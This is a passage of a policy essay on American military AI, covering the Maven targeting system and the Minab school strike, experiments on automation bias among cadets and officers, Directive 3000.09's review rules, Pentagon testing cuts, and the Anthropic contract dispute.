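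The military benefit is plausible but hard to measure. Attacking missile launchers and air defences quickly gives the enemy less time to use them, and the head of Air Force special operations credited AI with saving many aircraft in this war. But the number of targets hit does not show how many of the strikes were useful, or how many the American military could have carried out without Maven.

One strike in the war hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. AI's role in the deaths has not been established, but press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

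*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly also used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Both companies have strong reasons to avoid blame, but so do officials, who may find it convenient to blame a machine for a human decision.

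The three reported causes would each need a different remedy. If the intelligence was old, software could have read every record correctly and still recommended the school as a target. A more capable model alone would not fix that, and the Pentagon would need to check the age of its data and look at recent images before a strike. If people ignored warnings, the problem lies in how warnings reach commanders and who has to answer them. If officers accepted a recommendation because it came from a computer, which psychologists call automation bias, they may need more time, better training or a second opinion from someone who has not seen the software's answer. All three causes could be true at once.

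Advocates of speed can say that armies bombed the wrong buildings long before AI, and that better software might have detected the children. Critics can answer that Maven let American forces hit so many targets so quickly that an old mistake was more likely to lead to a strike before anyone caught it. Neither side can settle this without knowing what Maven showed its users. But the strike undermines the common reassurance that a human makes the final decision, because this is a safeguard only if that person has the time and information to reach a different answer from the machine's.

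### What so few cases can prove

Patriot's record in 2003 includes only 11 shots, two of which hit friendly aircraft. If the chance of such a mistake was the same for each shot, this record is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Nobody can calculate a general failure rate for military AI from so few shots, especially since Patriot's software was much simpler than a modern AI model. The case is more useful for showing how a failure can happen and how a military reacts to it.

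Failures of air defence and targeting are also easier to see than successes. A dead pilot or a bombed school leads to an inquiry, but a correct decision not to fire on an airliner does not. The bias is probably reversed for cheap drones, because manufacturers advertise their hits and soldiers share videos of burning tanks more often than videos of drones that crashed without hitting anything. The public record therefore probably makes Patriot look somewhat worse than it was, and Ukrainian drones somewhat better.

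Investigations can take years, and people draw conclusions while they wait. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military had needed more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. The Pentagon's silence on Minab after nine months is therefore not unusual, but officials can keep using the same methods in the meantime. On 1 March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E jets over Kuwait, according to US Central Command. All the crew survived. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats the incident as a warning about AI, but it quotes a retired service member who found it "puzzling" how it could have happened. The incident is weak evidence about software until someone establishes the cause.

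Even a finished inquiry may misjudge how much of a failure was human error and how much was machine error. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew mistook it for an attacking jet. Investigators blamed the crew for seeing the attack they expected. Later studies put more blame on information overload and awkward displays. Ding counted more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the Pentagon's 153-page report, and none to RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system. The same could happen with Minab if investigators look only at the officers who approved the strike. To learn whether AI contributed, they would need to establish what Maven displayed, how old its data were, and who saw the warnings before the bomb fell.

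## What experiments show about trust in military AI

Press reports attributed the Minab strike partly to over-reliance on AI. In experiments, though, American cadets followed an AI's wrong advice less often than civilians did, and Israeli military personnel tended to distrust targeting software. The cadets relied more on a system when researchers told them it had been extensively tested, even though it was no more accurate than one they were told had not.

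### Misuse and disuse

In 1995 the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on a malfunctioning navigation system. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

The psychologists Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), call relying too much on automation "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". They found that trust, workload and risk all affect whether people use a machine, but individuals differ so much that their choices are hard to predict. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) adds that people may not notice they have a choice, or may misjudge how well they or the machine would do.

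Automation bias is a form of misuse. Algorithm aversion, a form of disuse, is the tendency to reject a computer's advice despite good evidence for following it.

Asking soldiers how much they trust a system does not show which mistake they will make. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured behaviour instead. In most of them, people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. Researchers can sort the results into four groups.

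| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Disuse |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

Trust is well calibrated when most of a person's decisions are to accept a correct answer from the AI or reject a wrong one. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough to measure this, because someone who accepts every answer from a very accurate system will make few mistakes but may never notice a wrong answer.

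### Friend or enemy?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on trust in AI that used a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

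Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then offered advice, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers said the teammate either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained.

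People who knew little about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after getting its advice. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they come to know more.

The main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the curve shows who relied on AI most but not necessarily who relied on it too much. The results for people who had done badly during practice are better evidence of overreliance. About half of the changes made by those with little background in AI were to the right answer, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

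Telling people that an AI had been extensively tested made them about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer after its advice. The effect was larger among people with perfect practice scores, who changed their answers about 20% of the time when the AI was described as extensively tested and 16% of the time when it was not. The effect was smaller among people who distrusted AI in general. This suggests that test results will persuade some users much more than others.

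The participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, and no lives depended on their answers. They also did only one kind of task, in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

### The same test at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

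| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Changed answer after advice from a teammate still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer after advice from a "tested" teammate | 8.5% | 11.7% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice from the AI. This could be partly because they were better at the task. When practicing, the civilians did little better than guessing, so they didn't have much basis for rejecting the AI's advice. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. West Point's training may explain it, but so may the academy's careful selection of students, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

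The cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answers when the teammate, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. This supports the argument that testing makes soldiers use a system more. Kahn and colleagues see the increase as a sign of justified confidence.

That interpretation is too generous, because the researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right. The "tested" teammate was no more accurate than the other one, and the cadets knew about the testing only from what the researchers told them, so a false claim would have worked just as well as a true one. A military that wants its soldiers to use AI can therefore increase their trust somewhat by announcing that it has tested the system, but it needs real tests to ensure that the trust is deserved.

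Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. In the easier rounds with AI advice, 44% of the cadets' decisions counted as algorithm aversion and only 3.9% as automation bias. The aversion figure is probably much too high. It comes from 516 decisions, about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who had the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

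### Rules and the trust of senior officers

Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). These colleges teach experienced officers, some of whom will become generals and admirals. Each officer read about a war against an equally strong enemy in which the US Army used a new AI system. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the system and its results to estimate how much each affected trust.

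| Change in the description | Effect on trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International oversight instead of none | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
| Most civilian deaths instead of two at most | −0.31 |
| A different foreign country also has the system | No clear effect |

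Oversight raised trust almost as much as a large improvement in precision. American oversight earned almost the same average rating as international oversight (0.66 and 0.67). These results are evidence that soldiers do not see rules only as obstacles. The officers also did not trust a system more because China or Russia had it. Competition with China may be a reason for Washington to buy AI, but it does not seem to make officers more confident that the AI works.

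Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, describes the officers as doubtful about working with machines, but most of their average ratings were slightly on the trusting side of neutral. The officers also rated imaginary systems whose results they already knew, whereas a real commander has to decide before the casualties are known.

Officers may also use systems they distrust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve AI weapons without trusting them, which he called a serious problem. This also limits what his survey can show about use, because an officer may use a system they rated low if ordered to, or switch off one they rated high when under fire.

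### Do explanations help?

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real targeting decisions by testing 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a detailed replica of an AI system that recommends targets. According to its abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion.

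Explanations can make good recommendations more convincing, which is useful, but they can also make bad ones more convincing. For example, software could clearly explain a recommendation that rests on outdated records. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. Designs that made users check the advice worked better.

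Wider research is also mixed. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which changes to a system or its presentation helped people rely on it appropriately, five in which the changes made reliance less appropriate, and six with no clear effect. Nearly all the studies used novices.

Explanations can also distract busy people. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 Army pilots on a computer task that involved doing several flying-related jobs at once. When the software estimated that a pilot was overloaded, it either took over one of the jobs by itself or let the pilot decide whether it should. The display showed what the automation was doing and why in only some sessions.

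In a study of 24 pilots by Vogl and colleagues, explanations from the AI increased the pilots' workload and did not clearly increase their trust, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest effect on trust. Letting pilots decide when to hand over a job helped them calibrate how much they relied on the AI, and its effect on trust was large (η² = 0.34, where researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large). Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the explanations by default and showing them when they are needed. However, an analyst with half an hour to study a target can use an explanation that a pilot in combat has no time to read.

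### Pilots who let AI fly

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) studied nine evaluation pilots' trust in an autonomous agent during nine live-flight dogfight scenarios. The agent controlled the aircraft while the pilot managed other parts of the mission. The researchers recorded how often pilots switched the agent off, how much they looked up to check on it and how hard they were working. These measures can show distrust within seconds, much sooner than a questionnaire can. But the researchers had not yet worked out whether the pilots trusted the agent too much or too little.

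Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) reports that pilots did their other tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload when a system helped them divide their attention. The flights were real, but the researchers only simulated the AI's control of the aircraft, so the experiment is better evidence about how to help pilots supervise an AI than about whether an AI deserves their trust.

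The research agency DARPA partly funded that work through its Air Combat Evolution programme, which aims to increase human trust in autonomous aircraft. In the programme's best-known trials, an AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights while a human pilot sat in the cockpit for safety. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials praised the results but refused to give the AI's win-loss record, citing national security. Without that record, outsiders cannot judge how much to trust the AI.

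In another DARPA test, a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Whether this was disuse or good judgement depends on whether the assistant was safe.

The Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, an older technology, takes control when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied what made test pilots trust it and found that efforts to demonstrate and verify its reliability mattered. This is better evidence for the value of testing than the label at West Point, because the pilots were judging a real system. But avoiding the ground is a much narrower task than winning a dogfight, where an opponent may try to deceive the software.

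### Software that plans battles

In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI for battle planning in a series of two-week experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, software that matched weapons to targets produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human operators produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the software's plans were not viable. A Space Force general told The War Zone that it might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies.

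This still leaves time for people to check the plans. If an officer spent a minute on each of the ten, the whole process would take about ten minutes instead of 16.

In the third experiment, American, British and Canadian operators worked with software that planned more complex operations. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that the best software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of them were viable, while people typically took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. This compares the best software with typical human performance. Weather was also not a main focus, and organizers added its effects by hand, so the result does not show that developers had solved the problem with clouds.

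Henley writes that operators were sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it. One lieutenant called some of its plans "about 80% solutions", but found them a useful starting point. This supports the case for early fielding, because it suggests soldiers can learn to use imperfect software within days. But Henley gives no measurements of trust, and the operators had time to improve the plans. The organizers reported no hallucinations, which are a particular risk with language models.

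The Army has also tried language models in war games at its Command and General Staff College. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that the rest of the Army do the same, to analyse possible plans faster and more thoroughly. A staff college is a good place to find out where the models fail, because a bad plan there only wastes time.

### Winning back lost trust

Soldiers may distrust a faulty system and avoid using it even after engineers fix it. But the operators in the Air Force experiment became more trusting despite seeing flawed plans, so errors do not always drive users away. However, those operators had started with low expectations, and the flawed plans they saw on a screen had not killed anyone they knew. The surveys of cadets and war college officers measured trust at only one point in time. A better test of "safety later" would follow the same unit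 as it used a faulty system, received a repaired version and decided whether to use it again.

### When more trust does harm

Suppose a soldier identifies aircraft correctly 77% of the time, as the cadets did in practice. Always following an AI that is right 90% of the time would raise the soldier's accuracy by 13 percentage points, while always following one that is right half the time would lower it by 27. When the soldier and the AI disagree, the first AI is right about 73% of the time and the second 23%, assuming the soldier's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated. Training that makes soldiers more willing to accept advice would therefore help with the first AI and do serious harm with the second.

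Better software does not remove the danger of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. After hundreds of correct recommendations, a crew has little reason to check the next one and can miss an error. Crews can prepare for this by practising with advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong.

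Standard procedures can undo such training. Kahn and colleagues warn that these procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A crew could then have to act on a recommendation it suspected was wrong.

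## Whether safety rules are what slows American fielding

Safety work takes time, but public evidence suggests other problems delay American military AI more. Government auditors and drone specialists mostly blame immature technology, slow contracting, mismatched budgets and incompatible software. In 2025 the Pentagon cut its independent testing office by more than half, and a year later auditors found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver weapons quickly.

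### How a military AI system reaches service

Suppose the Army wants software that finds enemy vehicles in drone video. It needs money from Congress and a contract with a company. The company needs military footage to train the software. Security officials have to authorize the software to run on military networks, and testers have to find out whether it works. If the software becomes part of a weapon, lawyers must review it, and some autonomous weapons also need the approval of senior officials.

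| Step | What can delay it | Is it safety work? |
|---|---|---|
| Money and contract | Yearly budgets, arguments over price and terms, too few buyers who understand AI | No |
| Data | Secret or unlabelled footage, disputes over who owns it | Mostly no |
| Security authorization | Several offices repeating the same review | Partly: it protects the network but does not measure accuracy |
| Testing | Too few testers, ranges and realistic targets | Yes |
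| Weapons review | Missing evidence, busy senior officials | Yes, and legal work too |
| Production and training | Too few factories, parts and instructors | Mostly no |

The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* examined 13 AI purchases by several agencies. It lists testing as a hurdle alongside scarce expertise, data rights, slow contracting, contract terms and prices.

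There is little public data on how long each step of fielding takes, so it is hard to show that any one step causes the delay. Hegseth complained in January 2026 of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", but he did not separate safety reviews from the rest. In November he issued guidance to speed up approvals for buying and fielding weapons against drones. Vincent (2026) calls these approvals "historically lengthy" in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, but they cover purchasing as well as safety.

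The other steps in fielding can take only days. A Pentagon official told reporters that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. The department could probably move this fast because it already had a contract with Google and a secure platform for its models. But we can infer little from this example about how long a careful test of targeting software should take.

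Cutting a step from a project saves only the time that step adds. In an invented example, a project takes 30 months: 12 to get funding, eight for the contract and data, four for security authorization and six for testing. Skipping testing would cut the total to 24 months. Halving the time for funding, contract and data would cut it to 20 months and keep every test. If testing could also start at the same time as security authorization, it would add only two months to the project.

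### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is the safety rule people most often suspect of holding back American weapons. It dates from 2012, and the latest public version is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general to count as a selection. A drone with that instruction is therefore autonomous.

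Both kinds of weapon need realistic tests against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also give the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second.

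The first review covers the weapon's design. Officials check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will stop or request instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that there is a plan for testing it. By the second review, the developers must have test results, trained operators, a clear way to switch the weapon off and a system for detecting when conditions change. They must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended, as Ukrainian developers do when Russian troops start using a new decoy.

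Many weapons with some autonomy are exempt from the senior review.

| Example | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has selected | No, because a person chose the target |
| A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor supervises | No, because it defends a ship with people on board |
| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it recognizes | Yes, twice |
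| The same drone, retrained to attack radars | Yes, again, if the change is substantial |
| Software that recommends targets for an officer to approve | Generally no |
| Software that attacks computer networks by itself | No, because the directive does not cover cyber weapons |

The kinds of AI that have mattered most in recent wars therefore mostly do not need the senior review. It would not delay the guidance that Ukrainian pilots use for the last few hundred metres of a flight, or a system like Maven as long as people choose the targets. It would probably not apply to a Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode either, although Patriot's failures in 2003 are among the best documented of any automatic weapon. The directive's testing requirements would still apply.

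### Whether the directive has blocked anything

No public evidence shows that officials have ever rejected a weapon under the directive. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group that advises developers. Specialists told Breaking Defense that these additions would help people get weapons through the process and that the new version imposed no major new limits.

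The directive calls for developers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks only to an acceptable level, and specifies that this does not mean eliminating risk "by never engaging targets". In cases of urgent military need, such as a war over Taiwan, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

The lack of known rejections is only weak evidence that the directive causes no delay, because the Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons it has reviewed. A company might also abandon an idea because it expects trouble, or add a human operator only to avoid the review, and outsiders would never hear about it.

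Officers who misunderstand the rules could also be more cautious than the rules require. The Pentagon told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive requires human judgement, but not an operator in the loop, and it sets out how officials can approve a weapon that picks its own targets. An officer who believed the Pentagon's statement might reject a project that the directive allows.

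CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) makes the best case that caution has drawbacks. Russia has come closest to a fully autonomous drone with the V2U, which it developed without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western militaries accept. CSIS warns that Russia learns from every engagement, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". But it wants the United States to respond by experimenting with autonomy in its own training and exercises. The directive already allows this before the second review, because its definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

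### What held back Replicator

Replicator is a more concrete test of what causes delay because it had a deadline. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Three months later, Bajak (2023) warned in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that developing and buying them posed immense technological and personnel challenges.

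By the deadline the military had reportedly received hundreds of systems instead of thousands. According to press reports in 2025, deliveries fell short because some of the drones and boats were unreliable, others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers, and the Pentagon struggled to find software that could control different companies' machines together. None of these problems came from a weapons review. The unreliable machines needed more engineering and testing.

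The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025. Its first budget was $225 million, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it in the 2027 financial year. CSIS thinks buying drones is easier than building software that combines intelligence, assigns missions and keeps track of thousands of machines. Ukraine has such a system, Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. They added functions as soldiers needed them, and Delta now helps Ukraine manage around 400 types of drone.

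The US military tends to start with a plan to connect everything, then spend years trying to get it to the troops. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven the backbone of its plan to connect all the services, but the Army, Navy and Air Force are each still building their own systems. Drone makers also supply separate control software. In May the Army brought companies together at Fort Carson, Colorado, for Operation Jailbreak, where they tried to make their systems exchange data. CSIS says the United States has enough money, talent and industrial capacity, and blames "the architecture of the effort itself".

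Money can also run out between a successful prototype and a purchase. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a GAO study found finished technologies often languish as "forever prototypes". The people who develop a technology often have different priorities from those who would have to pay for it. Skipping tests would not help a working prototype that has no buyer.

### What happened when the Pentagon cut its testers

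The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges whether new weapons work before they reach the troops. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. By September the office was back up to 45 posts, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, a Defense News article about a June 2026 GAO report.

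The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in one year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. Even with the shorter list, the office now has almost four programmes for each civilian post, up from about two.

Hegseth explained his wider reforms that November by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would accept more failed purchases so that troops would less often go without something they needed. This is reasonable when a failure shows up before the Pentagon has bought many copies. But if nobody notices a weapon's fault until it reaches combat, the troops bear the risk.

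If the testing office had been a major cause of delay, the cuts should have made deliveries faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that the Pentagon "continues to struggle to deliver technologies quickly and within budget". Some of the most expensive programmes were postponing their milestones. This is only a rough test, because large weapons take many years to develop and some of the time saved may not show yet.

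The middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast track for fielding new technology, provides better evidence. In February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of its roughly 110 programmes. The office can hardly have slowed the other 95 or so, although the armed services also run their own tests.

GAO found that the cuts increased the risk of a dangerous weapon reaching the troops, but not that this had happened. Staff told the auditors that they were now responsible for programmes outside their background, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That is a serious gap, given how many drones jamming has disabled in Ukraine. The cuts could even cause delays, because the office has to approve test plans for the programmes it oversees and a smaller staff may take longer.

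GAO has proposed better testing as a way to deliver weapons sooner. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations for getting weapons to troops faster, including updates to the Pentagon's testing policies. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) summarizes them. In July 2026 GAO argued that the Pentagon could deliver weapons faster if it required technologies to be mature before building a weapon around them. For example, an early test of a drone's radio might take a few weeks, while redesigning the drone after production has begun could take a year.

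The Pentagon's rules on responsible AI are also unlikely to cause much delay, because developers do not have to follow them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks of using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

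Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had at least begun to apply the principles. The officials said better access to experts would help, so a shortage of people who know how to do safety work may account for some of the time it takes.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier's limits on how the military may use its product can also keep a system out of service. Hegseth's January strategy tried to prevent this by asking for contracts that allow "any lawful use". Supporters can argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. But a model may not be reliable enough for some lawful uses, and the company that built it may know this before the military does.

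Anthropic tested the policy during contract negotiations in February 2026 by insisting on its own limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules and declared the company a "supply chain risk". Many federal agencies still used Claude in some way after that, and by September the dispute was in federal court.

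In July the Air Force ordered the removal of Anthropic's products, which went much further than refusing to buy Claude for weapons. Contractors that disobeyed risked losing all their Pentagon business. The Air Force suspended the order within a month. National Security Agency officials defended their use of Anthropic's Mythos model, and one former senior official said that ending that use would have been "unilateral disarmament".

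Advocates of speed can blame Anthropic, since the dispute would not have arisen if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. They can also argue that a military should not depend on a company that might withdraw its product during a war. Critics can answer that the two limits left Claude available for everything else, including searching for software flaws, and that the Pentagon's response put those uses at risk. Public accounts of the dispute do not name a weapon or mission that the limits delayed. Pentagon officials say they never lost immediate access to the best AI. If that is true, neither Anthropic's limits nor the ban on its products delayed the military much. But their claim is hard to reconcile with what National Security Agency officials said about Mythos.

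### Faster adoption and more testing in one order

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11) blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". It also orders rigorous testing and requires AI to be reliable and controllable.

The White House set deadlines for much of this work. Officials had 90 days to plan for more computing power and an AI test range, and 120 days to begin a curriculum on what AI can and cannot do. The range could make testing both faster and better, because developers would not each have to find their own test site, but the memorandum makes the range depend on money from Congress. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as how an agency detects and recovers from a malfunction or attack, but gives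 no public instructions for it, though these may be in a classified annex.

Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can make an exception for up to a year, for instance to test a model or meet an urgent operational need, but it must report each exception to the White House. These exceptions could spare the military another sudden order to remove a useful product.

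Experts disagree about whether the memorandum, NSPM-11, puts speed or safety first. Small Wars Journal sees a shift to speed. Klare sees a more cautious administration, worried about flawed models and suppliers with their own agendas. In the assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen rejects both descriptions and says the memorandum is about the government's dependence on AI that it did not design and cannot replicate, which means it has to build its own means of checking whether the technology can be trusted. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested the leading models on a voluntary basis. NSPM-11 brings the testing into the national security agencies and makes good performance a condition of the contract.

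Horowitz finds the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability sensible, but thinks many people will not believe that this White House will accept limits on its own power. He and Nguyen both want Congress involved. Nguyen wants it to write the main safeguards into law and pay for independent evaluation, because the memorandum leaves open whether companies, the president, the courts or Congress should decide which uses are off limits.

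In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy organization EPIC objects that the memorandum, NSPM-11, cancelled a Biden policy that came with a detailed framework. The framework banned some uses of AI, listed others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 requires agencies to respect rights and privacy but gives little guidance on how. EPIC is mainly concerned with civil liberties, but vague rules can also cause delay. An official unsure what the rules require may ask for an extra review, while another may approve the same system without any.

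### The missing directive and the new command

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the new version was due on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon had not published one by early December. It may have finished the update, but until it publishes it, developers outside the department have only the 2023 text to work from.

Deciding what the directive should cover is difficult. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the current definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS wants a broader definition that includes software which selects targets and directs other weapons to attack them. This would close a gap, because a single program could eventually command thousands of drones. But it would also put more systems through senior review, causing some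 of the delay that the current directive mostly avoids.

The Pentagon's largest reform targets a different obstacle, the division of drone work among many offices. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered a single manager for uncrewed systems who would report directly to the department's leaders. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

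A memorandum of 30 November calls for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and for the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The project's leaders must also discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, because creating this kind of command requires a law. They say Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes their mission statement, which refers to building cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and at scale but does not mention testing.

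The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to promote both speed and safety. In its draft of the annual defence policy bill, completed on 10 June, it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and proposed a robotics command of its own. It also proposed turning the directive's review process into law, so that a future secretary could not simply rewrite it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the other safeguards:

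- operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control;
- the system must keep records of how it selected its targets;
- the Pentagon must collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- no AI may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The text closely follows a Democratic bill, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it, so support for these safeguards extends beyond critics of the administration. A committee draft has no force unless both chambers and the president agree to it. Collecting failure data would be particularly useful for speed, because developers could learn from another team's mistake without repeating it.

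The draft would require the independent testing office to make sure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

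## Whether American haste or restraint changes what China does

Advocates of speed fear that China will take the lead if the United States slows down to test its weapons. Critics fear that American haste will make China rush too, leaving both militaries with weapons they cannot rely on. China will probably build military AI whatever the United States does, but American choices could still affect how quickly and carefully China builds it.

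### A race in which caution costs points

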